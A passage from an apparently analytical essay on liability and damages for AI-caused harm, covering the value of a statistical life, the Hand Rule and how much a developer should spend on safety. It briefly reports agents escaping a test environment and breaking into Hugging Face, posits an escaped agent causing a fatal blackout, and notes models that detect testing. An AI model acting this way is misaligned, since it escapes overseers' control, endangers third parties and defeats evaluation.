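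No reported losses from these incidents come close to those of a large natural disaster, but that is weak evidence about how bad the next one could be. The damage from a break-in depends on which systems the agent reaches and what it does there. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about a test. The same skills could do far more harm if used against a hospital or a power company.

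A short record also can't rule out rare disasters. Suppose 20 such incidents happen and none becomes a catastrophe. If each had a 14 percent chance of becoming one, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none did (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the chance were 1 percent, 20 incidents would usually pass without a catastrophe. Yet a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion loss adds $1 billion to the expected cost of each incident.

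This calculation treats the incidents as independent and equally dangerous. But AI agents are becoming more capable, which makes older incidents a poorer guide, and developers learn from each incident and may close the gap that allowed it. So the small damages are weak evidence either way. The incidents are much better evidence about the early steps of a causal model, because they show that agents can escape a test environment and get into another company's computers.

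### How economists value a death

When US agencies first used cost-benefit analysis in the 1960s and 1970s, they valued a death at the victim's lost future earnings. Many people thought this far too low, since families do not value each other mainly for their pay. Agencies now use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes as a value for reductions in risk, not for life itself.

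Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare the pay of workers in jobs with different death rates, allowing for other things that affect pay. If workers accept $1,000 a year less for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower yearly risk of death, their value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists also look at what people pay for safer cars or bicycle helmets, or ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk.

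The department got its figure of $9.1 million, in 2012 dollars, by averaging nine wage studies whose estimates ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million. It excluded six others, two of them because it found their results, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, implausibly high. The official figure therefore depends partly on which results the department found plausible, since including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million.

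The department updates the figure each year with the formula

*V₁ = V₀ × (P₁/P₀) × (I₁/I₀)^ε*

Here *V* is the value of a statistical life, *P* is the price level, *I* is real income, and 0 and 1 mark the old and new years. The exponent *ε* measures how fast the value rises with income. The US Department of Transportation sets it at 1, so a 10 percent rise in real income raises the value by 10 percent. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million in 2025 prices.

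Other agencies use slightly different values, and none claims much precision. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted to the year of the analysis. But EPA has argued against putting a money value on the benefits of air pollution rules, and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls its arguments unsupported.

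Wage studies are imperfect because workers may misjudge how dangerous their jobs are, and people who take risky jobs may feel differently about risk than others do. The transportation department also uses one value for everyone, whatever their age or income. An analyst could instead value each year of life. Kearsley puts that value at about $611,000, using a 3 percent annual discount rate for future years. For someone with the equivalent of ten years left after discounting, the total is about $6.1 million, less than half the standard figure.

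### When the risk is large, or everyone could die

The method assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk, which is reasonable for small risks. At $14.2 million per death prevented, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk is worth $1,420 to the average person. Removing a 1-in-10 risk would be worth $1.42 million, more than most people have. The transportation department therefore warns against using a constant value for much larger risks.

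The method still works when an accident would kill many people, as long as each person's risk beforehand is small. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening this year and would kill 10,000 of about 340 million Americans, all equally at risk. Each person's risk is about 1 in 3.4 million, and removing it is worth about $4 to each of them. If the accident could only strike one town of 20,000 people, each resident's risk would be 1 in 200, and by the same arithmetic removing it would be worth $71,000 to each of them. The expected number of deaths is the same, but $71,000 is far more than wage studies can support.

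Adding up deaths one by one also treats 10,000 deaths in one disaster like 10,000 separate accidents. It leaves out the added harm of losing a town, or of losing so much of a family that nobody is left to look after the children. People might well pay extra to prevent that, but wage studies can't show how much.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) estimates the loss if everyone on Earth died. It discusses lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. At $5 million a life and six billion people, the loss is $30 quadrillion. Johnson then shows how easily the figure changes. Counting every year of life until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable raises it to $3.87 septillion. If no sum could make up for the end of the world, the loss is infinite, and any risk above zero is too expensive.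 Under American common law, the loss might be nothing, because courts award no damages for death itself and no family would be left to sue.

The judge Richard Posner had earlier valued human extinction at $600 trillion when he assessed another accelerator. He used only $50,000 per life, because he suspected that people demand very little to accept extremely small risks, and doubled the total to account for future generations. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. For small risks, the transportation department's rule that payment is proportional to risk is closer to Johnson's view. But wage studies involve risks like 1 in 10,000, so they can't show what people would pay to avoid a risk of 1 in 10 million.

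Posner calculated that the accelerator would have a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of the inputs slightly and got a net gain of $1.1 billion, which he takes as proof that such calculations are meaningless. His example proves less than that, partly because he seems to have left out Posner's doubling, and including it would have cut the gain to about $950 million. More importantly, the loss became a gain because he raised the estimated benefits of the research, and this would have happened even at Posner's value for human extinction. But the value of a life clearly can decide the outcome, since using $5 million a life instead of $50,000 would have raised Posner's expected loss from $500 million to $50 billion.

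The $30 quadrillion figure makes sense only as a rate for tiny risks. At that rate, each person would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or $30 billion altogether. Removing a 1-in-10 chance would take $500,000 from each person, which few could pay. Even the $30 billion is probably too high for people then alive, because the $5 million value per life came from studies of American workers' wages, and most of the world is poorer. But it leaves out future generations, and including them would raise it.

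The two approaches differ most for extinction. Nobody would be left with medical bills or lost support, so the needs-based total is zero and insurance would be useless. But the full value of preventing extinction is larger than that of preventing any other loss.

### One incident, two totals

In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down power across a large region in winter. Ten thousand people die, and households and businesses lose $30 billion. All the victims are third parties. The developer has $30 billion in assets available to pay claims.

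Suppose each death costs the survivors $1.5 million in lost support. This is between the $890,000 of lost earnings in the earlier example of a parent earning $60,000 and the $2.1 million of life insurance that Kotlikoff's software recommended for a higher-income family. The needs-based total is then 10,000 × $1.5 million + $30 billion, or $45 billion.

If each death counts as $13 million, a little below current official figures, the full-value total is 10,000 × $13 million + $30 billion, or $160 billion. Lost support is not added separately, because the amount people pay to reduce their risk of death already reflects the value of protecting their incomes and families. Even the smaller total is more than the developer could pay. Whether a court would award something closer to the smaller or the larger total is a separate question.

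Both totals change a lot with the assumptions. In the table, amounts are in billions of dollars, and each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Needs-based total | Full-value total |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 45 | 160 |
| 1,000 deaths | 31.5 | 43 |
| 100,000 deaths | 180 | 1,330 |
| Lost support of $0.5 million per death | 35 | 160 |
| Lost support of $3 million per death | 60 | 160 |
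| Value of $6.6 million per death | 45 | 96 |
| Value of $21.5 million per death | 45 | 245 |
| Property and business loss of $10 billion | 25 | 140 |
| Property and business loss of $100 billion | 115 | 230 |

The number of deaths matters most and is the hardest to predict. With 1,000 deaths the two totals are fairly close, because property makes up most of both, but with 100,000 the full-value total is more than seven times the needs-based one. The needs-based total depends more on who dies. If most victims were retired and supported nobody, it would fall to little more than the $30 billion of property and business loss, while the official value per death would stay the same.

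Injuries could add a lot to the losses. The transportation department values preventing a serious injury at 10.5 percent of the value of preventing a death, or about $1.4 million here. If 20,000 people suffered serious injuries and each needed $200,000 of care, the needs-based total would rise by $4 billion and the full-value total by about $31 billion.

Business losses are the easiest to overstate. If a blackout closes a shop and its customers go to a competitor, the owner loses money but the economy may lose very little. The needs-based total should include the lost sale because the owner still needs the money, but an estimate of the harm to society should subtract the competitor's gain. If subtracting such gains and improving backup power reduced business losses to $10 billion, the developer could pay the needs-based total from its own assets, although the full-value total would still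 be more than four times those assets.

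## Which measure of damages fits harm to third parties?

In the invented blackout, the needs-based total was $45 billion and the full-value total was $160 billion. The total a court should aim for depends on the purpose of damages. Viscusi names three possible purposes in *Pain and Suffering*: giving injurers the right incentive to prevent harm, making victims as well off as they were before, and providing the insurance victims would have chosen for themselves.

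If someone wrecks a $20,000 car, a payment of $20,000 serves all three purposes. For the woman who might lose the sight in one eye, each purpose would need a different payment. The right sum would be $140,000 for the incentive, $165,000 (including her bills and lost earnings) to make her as well off as before, and $40,000 for the insurance.

Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, surveys the economic research and concludes that no single measure is best for every accident. The best award depends on whether money can replace what the victim lost, how the injurer and victim are related, which liability rule applies, and how easily the injurer can escape paying. For death and serious injury, she bases the incentive on the risk people faced before the accident, so the award is the total that everyone exposed would have demanded to accept that risk, divided by the expected number of accidents. Although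 no payment can make a dead person whole, this sum is finite even for a death because healthy people can enjoy the money.

### Customers pay for their own coverage

Customers pay for larger damage awards through higher prices. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Liability for Pain and Suffering* (Calfee and Winston 1993) gives the example of parents sending a child to a summer swimming camp. The parents might pay $100 to reduce the child's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which implies a value of $1 million per death prevented. If courts award $1 million for each death and the risk is 1 in 10,000, the camp must add about $100 to its fee. In effect, the parents have bought a $1 million insurance policy on their child's life, which they probably would not have chosen at that price.

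Calfee and Winston tested this with a survey of 2,020 members of a consumer panel. Some ranked cars with and without a safety package, and others ranked cars with and without extra life insurance. The rankings implied that drivers would pay $3,900 to halve their own risk of dying in the car. They would pay only $316 for $100,000 of coverage with an expected payout of $440. If the policy covered a child's death instead, they would pay $135 for an expected payout of $611. From such figures, Calfee and Winston estimated that full-value awards for the car accidents they studied would cost consumers about $7 billion a year more than the coverage was worth to them.

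That estimate is rough. The survey did not give the odds of dying in the car, so Calfee and Winston inferred them from what people would pay for safety. For a vaccine, the survey did give the odds, and people offered about the full expected payout. Avraham's criticism of the car safety package also applies to this survey. In many of the accidents behind the $7 billion, one driver hit someone else, so the victim had not bought anything from the person who caused the injury. Calfee and Winston also left out any effect of damages on safety, which they acknowledge could offset the loss.

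The argument works best if customers know the risks. A camp with careless lifeguards then loses business, so damages only have to provide insurance. But according to Arlen, consumers tend to underestimate hidden risks and overestimate small, well-publicized ones. A seller of a product with hidden dangers may take too little care unless it has to pay for the full loss.

Even then, a higher price can do harm. Arlen describes an argument from Calfee and Rubin's *Some Implications of Damage Payments for Nonpecuniary Losses* (1992). If people underestimate both a vaccine's side effects and the disease, too few get vaccinated, and large awards for side effects can reduce vaccination further by making the vaccine more expensive. Large awards could have the same effect on the use of an AI system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations.

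### Strangers cannot buy safety from the developer

The victims of the blackout have no agreement with the developer, so they are what Rubin, in *Treatment Decisions*, calls legal "strangers". They can't refuse the product, demand a discount for its risks or pay extra for a safer version. They also pay no premium through the product's price, so a large award doesn't force them to buy anything.

If the award is too small, a developer can save money by neglecting safety. In the earlier table of safety spending, spending $1 million cut the chance of an accident from 3 to 1 percent, and an accident did $100 million of harm. Suppose most of that harm is deaths, and the survivors' financial needs come to only $25 million. If courts award $25 million under strict liability, a developer that skips the safety spending expects to pay $750,000 in damages. One that spends the $1 million still expects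 to pay $250,000 in damages, for a total of $1.25 million. Skipping the spending therefore saves the developer $500,000, although it raises the expected cost to society by $1 million.

Negligence can work with smaller awards, because a careful developer owes nothing. If a careless developer has to pay for every accident, any award above about $33 million makes care the cheaper choice. But if courts can tell which accidents care would have prevented, a careless developer pays only for those, and the award has to exceed $50 million to make care cheaper. The table shows what the developer would do under each rule.

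| Rule | Payment above which care is cheaper | Award of $25 million | Award of $100 million, assets of $40 million | Award of $100 million, paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | careless | careless | careful |
| Negligence, careless developer pays for every accident | $33 million | careless | careful | careful |
| Negligence, careless developer pays only for accidents that care would have prevented | $50 million | careless | careless | careful |

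A negligence rule therefore only partly solves the judgment-proof problem. If the developer with $40 million pays only for the accidents that care would have prevented, it still gains by being careless, because carelessness saves it $1 million and costs it an expected $800,000.

The developer in the blackout has $30 billion of payable assets and no insurance, so an award of either $45 billion or $160 billion would bankrupt it. The choice of measure matters most for accidents that would not bankrupt the developer.

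A negligence rule also gives a careful developer no reason to release fewer risky systems, because the developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability gives it a reason, because each additional system adds to the damages it can expect to pay.

The full value matters under negligence even before a court considers damages. Arlen cites work by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showing that a court can't decide how much care is reasonable without knowing how large the harm would be. In the example, a court that counted only the $25 million of financial needs would find that the precaution prevents $500,000 of expected loss. It would then excuse the developer for not spending $1 million on the precaution, even though it prevents $2 million of expected harm.

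Viscusi would use the value of a statistical life to set the standard of care but not the damages, because he thinks damages that high would overinsure victims. This compromise can work if the damages are still high enough to deter carelessness. In the example, they would have to be at least $33 million, which is more than the survivors need.

Victims may also never find out who harmed them, or may never sue. Studies that Arlen cites found that fewer than 6 percent of victims of medical negligence receive compensation. Economists usually correct for this by dividing the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If victims could trace only half of AI-enabled cyberattacks to the model involved, the award would have to be twice the harm. But a high award can discourage a company from looking for its own failures, because what it finds may help victims sue. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman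 therefore propose much higher penalties for companies that fail to monitor, investigate and report than for those that do.

### Hand Rule damages

A court that wants to award the full value of a life needs a way to calculate it. Parents can't name a sum that would make up for the death of a child, but they regularly decide how much to spend on protecting one. In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, Cooter (2003) proposes that courts calculate the award from the precautions that reasonable people take.

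His method reverses a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the Hand Rule, a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The tipping point is

*B = p × L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and *L* is the loss. A court usually starts with *L* and asks whether the precaution was worth its cost. Cooter would start with a precaution that most people consider reasonable and solve for the loss, *L = B/p*. With the summer camp's figures, damages for a child's death would be $1 million.

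In one of his examples, an employer accidentally exposes a worker to a chemical that raises the worker's risk of dying from lung cancer from 1 to 2 percent. The worker would have paid $15,000 to avoid this. That includes $3,000 for the cost of moving house and higher insurance premiums, $5,000 to avoid the anxiety, and $7,000 to avoid the risk itself, which he would pay even if he never worried about it. If he dies of the cancer, Hand Rule damages are $15,000 divided by the 0.01 increase in risk, or $1.5 million. Counting only the expenses and the anxiety would give $800,000.

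The method is close to the one economists use to estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists measure what people actually do, but Cooter wants courts to correct for mistakes and selfishness. If most drivers underestimate the danger of texting, for example, their behavior is poor evidence of what a life is worth.

Cooter compares Hand Rule damages with actual awards, using a 1996 survey of US state courts. In the survey's 28 car-accident cases where the plaintiff won a wrongful-death claim, the median award was $927,125. The estimates he cites for the value of a statistical life include $2.5 million from federal highway officials and $5.9 million from an expert panel at EPA. He concludes that Hand Rule damages would substantially increase awards for fatal car accidents.

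The gap is probably smaller than the median suggests. A driver's or insurer's expected payment depends on the average award, and a few very large awards raised the average in the same 28 cases to $2.1 million. That is 84 percent of the highway officials' figure but only 36 percent of EPA's. Cooter warns that 28 cases are too few to be reliable, that some probably involved several deaths or punitive damages, and that some plaintiffs may have won on other claims. The sample also leaves out families who lost, settled or never sued, so it may overstate what injurers pay per death.

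The result also depends on which precaution the court chooses. Cooter cites Viscusi's finding that US safety rules cost from $100,000 per life saved, for unvented space heaters, to $72 billion, for a 1987 formaldehyde standard. Few people would call the second figure reasonable, but many rules between the two are debatable. There is little agreement yet on reasonable precautions for frontier AI, but a court could still use evidence from road or home safety to value a death that an AI system caused.

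Courts would also have to decide whether to award the same damages for every death. Wealthy parents spend more on safety, so basing damages on each family's own precautions would give them more for the death of a child. Cooter prefers a roughly uniform award, which would also be much easier to apply after an accident that killed thousands.

### Who should receive the money?

The full value may be the right amount for a developer to pay but more than the victim's family should receive. In the blackout, an award of $13 million per death would give each family $11.5 million more than the support it lost. The person who died might well have preferred a little more money while alive to that extra award for the family.

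Arlen describes a solution called decoupling, in which the injurer pays a different amount than the victim receives. The developer could pay $1.5 million to the family and $11.5 million to the state. But both sides would gain from settling privately. If they agreed on $6 million, the family would get $4.5 million more, the developer would save $7 million, and the state would get nothing. Shavell suggests that courts enforce only settlements registered with them and collect the state's share at registration. A developer that settled in secret would then risk a second lawsuit from the same family.

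Cooter would instead let people sell, before any accident happens, their right to sue. Parents could sell the right to damages for a child's death and spend the money on the child. The law currently prevents such sales, and Arlen doubts that a market would work. Even a working market would do little for catastrophic AI risk, because a claim against a developer that can't pay would sell for little.

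Full-value awards may overcompensate victims less than they seem to, because lawyers usually take a large share. Viscusi found that awards for pain and suffering were about equal to the standard fee, so a victim may be left with roughly enough to cover the financial loss. This applies much less to a full-value award for a death, since a family awarded $13 million would still have about $8.7 million after a one-third fee.

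Many victims also have too little insurance of their own. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that insurers often charge 30 to 40 percent more than expected claims. At a markup of about 30 percent, the woman in the earlier example would buy no coverage. Franzoni argues that expensive insurance justifies higher damages under strict liability and a stricter standard of care under negligence. Croley and Hanson would add that people may rationally want some coverage for non-financial losses.

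These replies are convincing for someone who survives with a serious injury, because extra money may let them live more independently. They are weaker for a death, especially if the victim had no dependants and the award goes to distant relatives. That is a reason to send part of the award to someone else, not to let the developer keep it, which would weaken its incentive to prevent future deaths.

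A large award to one victim can also reduce what others collect. In the blackout, the developer has $30 billion to pay all claimants. If all claims rank equally, the payments are as follows, in billions of dollars.

| | Financial loss | Received under needs-based awards | Received under full-value awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of the dead | 15 | 10 | 24.4 |
| Households and businesses with other losses | 30 | 20 | 5.6 |

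Full-value awards would give the families more than the support they lost, while people with wrecked homes and closed businesses would recover less than a fifth of their losses. If the state collected its share only after victims had recovered their financial losses, decoupling would avoid this, and the developer would still lose everything it had.

### What US courts award

US courts generally say damages should make the victim whole. They leave the amount largely to juries, which apply community standards instead of the victim's own valuation (Hoffmann and Hanemann 2005, *Torts and the Protection of “Legally Recognized” Interests*). A judge may not tell jurors to award what they would want in the victim's place. North Carolina's highest court criticized such an instruction as early as 1826. Asking jurors what they would pay to avoid a risk might break the same rule, so a court using Hand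 Rule damages would probably need evidence of what reasonable people pay.

Damages for death leave out most of the value of the life lost. Under the old common law, a person's claim died with him, so a defendant could owe less for killing someone than for injuring him. State legislatures responded with wrongful-death statutes, which let relatives recover their own losses. Some also passed survival statutes, which cover what the victim suffered between the injury and death. Damages under both kinds of statute usually exclude what life was worth to the person who died.

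States disagree about which of the relatives' losses count. When Cooter compared their rules in 2003, New York told juries to award damages only for economic losses, so the death of a retired man with no dependants might cost the injurer little more than the medical and funeral bills. California allowed damages for lost love and companionship but not for grief. Kansas allowed damages for grief but capped non-financial damages at $250,000.

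A cap keeps the total close to the needs-based amount. If every family in the blackout received $1.5 million for lost support and the Kansas maximum for everything else, the developer would pay $17.5 billion for the 10,000 deaths, compared with their full value of $130 billion. Caps reduce awards most when the person who died was a child or retired, because those deaths cause little financial loss.

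Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely economic losses, meaning lost income or profit when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court rejected its claim because the company did not own the ship. The rule has exceptions, and some scholars want courts to relax it for AI, but it would probably defeat many claims after an outage.

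An economic argument for some limit of this kind is that one business's lost profit is often partly a competitor's gain, as with the shop closed by a blackout. Arlen points out that society still loses something if the competitor's goods cost more to make, or if customers go without. A court that awarded no lost profits would therefore ignore real losses, though awarding all of them would make the developer pay for more than the net harm.

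Some harms have no clear claimant. An AI system that nearly causes a catastrophe may put millions of people at risk without causing a loss that anyone can claim. When Johnson wrote about the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, none had led to a ruling on the danger itself, because of problems with jurisdiction. Cooter says tort law nearly always compensates people only after an actual loss, partly because compensating everyone exposed to a risk would mean far more trials. Even actual losses may go uncompensated if they are small. A system that costs 100 million people $20 each does $2 billion of harm, but nobody would sue alone over $20. Class actions can help if the law recognizes the loss and the claims are similar enough. Otherwise, the developer faces the cost only through regulation, fees or fines, or through proposed remedies such as punitive damages for near misses.

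### France lets more people claim

French law more readily compensates both grief and lost profits. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault harms another person to repair the damage, and it is not limited to physical harm. French courts have no general rule against compensating purely economic loss, but claimants must show that the loss is certain and follows directly from the fault. Close relatives can claim for grief as well as lost support. Courts aim to compensate victims fully without letting them profit, and they do not normally add punitive damages.

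A developer could owe damages to more people after an accident in France than after the same accident in New York. But French awards for grief are usually tens of thousands of euros per relative, so the total for a retired person's death would still be far below the value of a statistical life. Letting more people claim is therefore not enough to make a developer pay the full value of the deaths it causes.

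### A chatbot user, hospital patients and an idle bakery

Three invented cases show how much the measure matters.

| Case | Needs-based amount | Full-value amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user with a permanent injury | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| Patients harmed by a cyberattack on a hospital | $18 million | $270 million |
| Bakery idled by an outage | $100,000 | $100,000 to the bakery, $30,000 to society |

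In the first case, a chatbot gives a paying subscriber bad medical advice. It costs her $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages and leaves her with a permanent injury, whose non-financial harm people would value at $300,000. Suppose this happens each year to 1 in 10,000 subscribers. Damages for financial losses alone would add $6 a year to each subscription, while full-value damages would add $36.

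Subscribers might still gain from full-value damages if those damages made the chatbot safer. Suppose the developer would halve the number of injuries if it faced full-value damages, but not if it faced smaller ones. The amount added to the price would fall to $18, of which $15 pays for coverage of non-financial losses. If that coverage is worth nothing to subscribers, they gain only if the new precautions cost less than $3 per subscriber.

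| Yearly cost per subscriber | Financial losses only | Full value, injuries halved |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to the price, before precautions | $6 | $18 |
| Non-financial risk she still bears | $30 | $15 |
| Total | $36 | $33 |

If the state collected the $15 and used it to lower taxes, precautions costing up to $18 would be worthwhile. So for well-informed adults who pay for the service, the needs-based amount is a reasonable starting point, and the case for a larger amount depends on how badly they misjudge the risk. The price gives less protection to someone who uses a free chatbot, and a child is even less able to judge the danger. Anyone else the user harms because of the chatbot's advice is a third party.

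In the second case, criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. Twenty patients die, and their families lose an average of $400,000 in support, which is low because many of the patients were old. Another 200 patients need $50,000 of extra treatment each and then recover. The financial needs total $18 million. If each death is instead valued at $13 million, the full value of the harm is $270 million.

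The patients are strangers to the developer, even if the hospital buys software from it, so the full-value amount is the better guide to what the developer should stand to lose. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would reduce the chance of such an attack by 1 percentage point. It would prevent $180,000 of expected loss by the needs-based measure and $2.7 million by the full-value measure, so the safeguard would be worth its cost only by the full-value measure.

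A US court might award nothing, however. The patients would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer could argue that the criminals caused the deaths or that the hospital had neglected its own security. If the court held both the developer and the hospital responsible, some states would let the patients collect the full award from either. That helps the patients if one can't pay, but it can leave the developer paying for the hospital's mistakes.

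In the third case, a bakery takes orders through a delivery company whose software depends on an AI model. The model goes down for a day, and the bakery loses $100,000 of profit. Competitors with the same costs pick up sales that earn them $70,000 of profit, so the net loss to society is $30,000, plus any inconvenience to customers. Money can replace what the bakery lost, so $100,000 would fully compensate it. But the loss the developer should have to consider when deciding how much to spend on preventing outages is closer to $30,000.

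The bakery would probably recover nothing from the developer in a US court, because the outage injured nobody and damaged no property. It could buy insurance against lost business or arrange another way to take orders. It can also judge the cost of a lost day far better than a patient can judge the risk of a cyberattack. If it bought the AI service directly from the developer, its contract would largely determine what it could claim.

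## How much should a developer spend on safety?

In the earlier table, a developer could spend nothing, $1 million or $2 million on safety, so we could find the best amount by comparing three totals. A real budget can be any size, and it should rise until the last dollar spent prevents a dollar of expected harm. Trout calls that amount the efficient level of care.

Using the rule requires an estimate of how spending changes the probability of an accident. For the invented blackout, which did $160 billion of harm, let the yearly probability be

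*p(x) = 0.05 × e^(−x)*

Here *x* is yearly safety spending in billions of dollars and *e* is about 2.718. The probability is 5 percent if the developer spends nothing, and every additional $0.69 billion halves it. Nobody has measured such a curve for a real AI system, but the shape is plausible because developers can take the cheapest and most effective precautions first.

The first dollar prevents $8 of expected harm. Once the developer has spent $1 billion, another dollar prevents $2.94. After $2 billion it prevents $1.08, and after $3 billion only $0.40. The best budget is therefore a little over $2 billion, the point where another dollar prevents just $1 of expected harm.

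The exact amount comes from minimizing the total of safety spending and expected harm, *x + 0.05e^(−x)L*, where *L* is the loss in billions. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, so *1 = 0.05e^(−x)L*, which gives

*x = ln(0.05L)*

where *ln* is the natural logarithm. For a loss of $160 billion, *x* is ln 8, or $2.08 billion. This leaves a 0.63 percent chance of a blackout each year and $1 billion of expected harm, which would cost more than $1 billion to remove.

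### A developer that cannot pay for the whole loss

A developer that cares only about its own costs will replace *L* with the loss it would bear itself. If it could pay any award but courts awarded only the needs-based total, that loss would be $45 billion. If it had only its $30 billion of payable assets and no insurance, it could lose at most $30 billion, whatever a court awarded. The table assumes strict liability and shows amounts in billions of dollars.

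| Loss the developer faces | Safety spending | Remaining yearly probability | Expected harm to society | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 3.33% | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| 45 | 0.81 | 2.22% | 3.56 | 4.37 |
| 160 | 2.08 | 0.63% | 1.00 | 3.08 |

The developer with $30 billion spends $1.67 billion a year less on safety than the best budget, which adds $4.33 billion to expected harm. With less than $20 billion, it would spend nothing on safety, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm.

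Money that a developer spends on safety is money that victims can't collect if an accident happens anyway. The victims in effect pay part of the safety bill, which gives the developer a reason to spend more. Trout credits this point to the economist Randolph Beard and adds that it matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the blackout example, it raises the developer's spending only from about $405 million to $424 million.

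Fear of losing the business could matter much more. If bankruptcy would also wipe out $50 billion of future profits that victims could never collect, the owners would stand to lose $80 billion in total, and the developer would spend $1.39 billion on safety. This incentive is weaker if managers care mainly about profits over the next few years.

Some developers now have far more than $30 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. A developer that could pay out all of this would spend $1.88 billion on safety in the blackout example, and the total social cost would be only slightly above the minimum.

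That probably overstates what victims could collect. Anthropic has signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion, most of which it can't cancel, and the cloud suppliers might compete with victims for its money. The cash would also fall far short in a worse disaster. With 100,000 deaths, the full-value total was $1.33 trillion, which would justify spending $4.20 billion on safety, but the developer would still spend $1.88 billion.

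### Judge Hand's test

A court that applies the Hand Rule, the cost-benefit test for negligence, to each further precaution will require the same spending as the spending rule, but a court that applies it to a whole budget can require too much. For example, spending $4 billion would prevent $7.85 billion of expected harm, so a court could find a developer negligent for not spending it, even though the last $1.92 billion would prevent only $0.85 billion of harm. It therefore makes sense that victims must identify a particular precaution that the developer left out.

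Even if a court set the right standard of care, a developer might spend too little on safety. Suppose the court treats spending $2.08 billion as reasonable care, and a developer that spends less must pay for every accident. A developer with $30 billion to lose would minimize its expected costs by spending $0.41 billion on safety and expecting to pay $1 billion in damages. The total of $1.41 billion is less than the $2.08 billion needed to meet the standard. The developer would meet the standard only if it had at least $59 billion to lose.

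$59 billion is also not enough if a careless developer pays only for the accidents that reasonable care would have prevented. A developer that falls slightly short of the standard pays only for the slight increase in accidents that results, so it gains by cutting its safety budget a little unless it faces the full $160 billion.

### Would liability above $200 billion buy more care?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict liability for AI catastrophes up to a cap. Trout argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably make developers scale back their activity without making them more careful, because safety spending on rare catastrophes responds little to incentives. He gives no calculation for the $200 billion figure.

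How much a developer should spend depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. In the table, the initial risk is 5 percent a year, and the developer's liability doubles from $200 billion to $400 billion. The developer can pay in full. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Spending that halves the risk | Safety spending | Remaining probability | Developer's spending plus expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
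| 0.069 | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0.05% → 0.025% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| 0.69, as in the blackout | 2.30 → 3.00 | 0.5% → 0.25% | 3.30 → 4.00 |
| 6.9 | 0 → 6.93 | 5% → 2.5% | 10.0 → 16.9 |
| 69 | 0 → 0 | 5% → 5% | 10.0 → 20.0 |
| 0.69, but half the risk is beyond reach | 1.61 → 2.30 | 3.0% → 2.75% | 7.6 → 13.3 |

With the original curve, doubling the developer's liability leads it to spend only $0.7 billion more on safety, which halves the remaining risk, so Trout's prediction fails. The prediction fails in a different way if halving the risk costs $6.9 billion. The developer then spends nothing on safety when its liability is $200 billion and almost $7 billion when its liability is $400 billion, so capping liability at $200 billion would remove its whole reason to take care.

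His prediction holds if spending barely affects the risk, or if half the risk remains no matter how much the developer spends. Doubling the liability then does little for safety but adds billions to the developer's costs. A developer that expected the system to earn $12 billion a year would release it under the lower cap and abandon it under the higher one.

Abandoning the system could be the right decision. If the harm would be $400 billion and nothing can reduce the 5 percent yearly risk, the system causes $20 billion in expected harm a year and earns $12 billion. Trout answers that frontier AI may bring large benefits that developers can't charge for, so liability should not make it too expensive. That is a reason to weigh those benefits against the harm, but it doesn't support any particular cap.

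### When the probability is a guess

A developer that doesn't know the risk should usually plan for the average of the possible values, weighted by their likelihood. If there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 41 percent, the average is 5 percent, so the right budget is still $2.08 billion. A developer that planned for the most likely value, 1 percent, would spend only $0.47 billion.

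Uncertainty about the risk also makes it worth paying to learn more. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, a test that revealed the true figure would let the developer spend $0.47 billion on safety at 1 percent and $2.67 billion at 9 percent. The test would be worth about $510 million to a developer that faced the full $160 billion loss, but only about $260 million to one with $30 billion to lose. Limited assets therefore reduce what a developer will spend on finding dangers as well as on fixing them.

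Real tests are less conclusive because a model may know when someone is testing it. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

A developer's own estimate of the risk may also be too low. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. If ten companies estimate the same danger, the one with the lowest estimate will spend the least on precautions and release its products soonest. The leading companies could then be too optimistic even if the average company is not.

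### Research that also protects rivals

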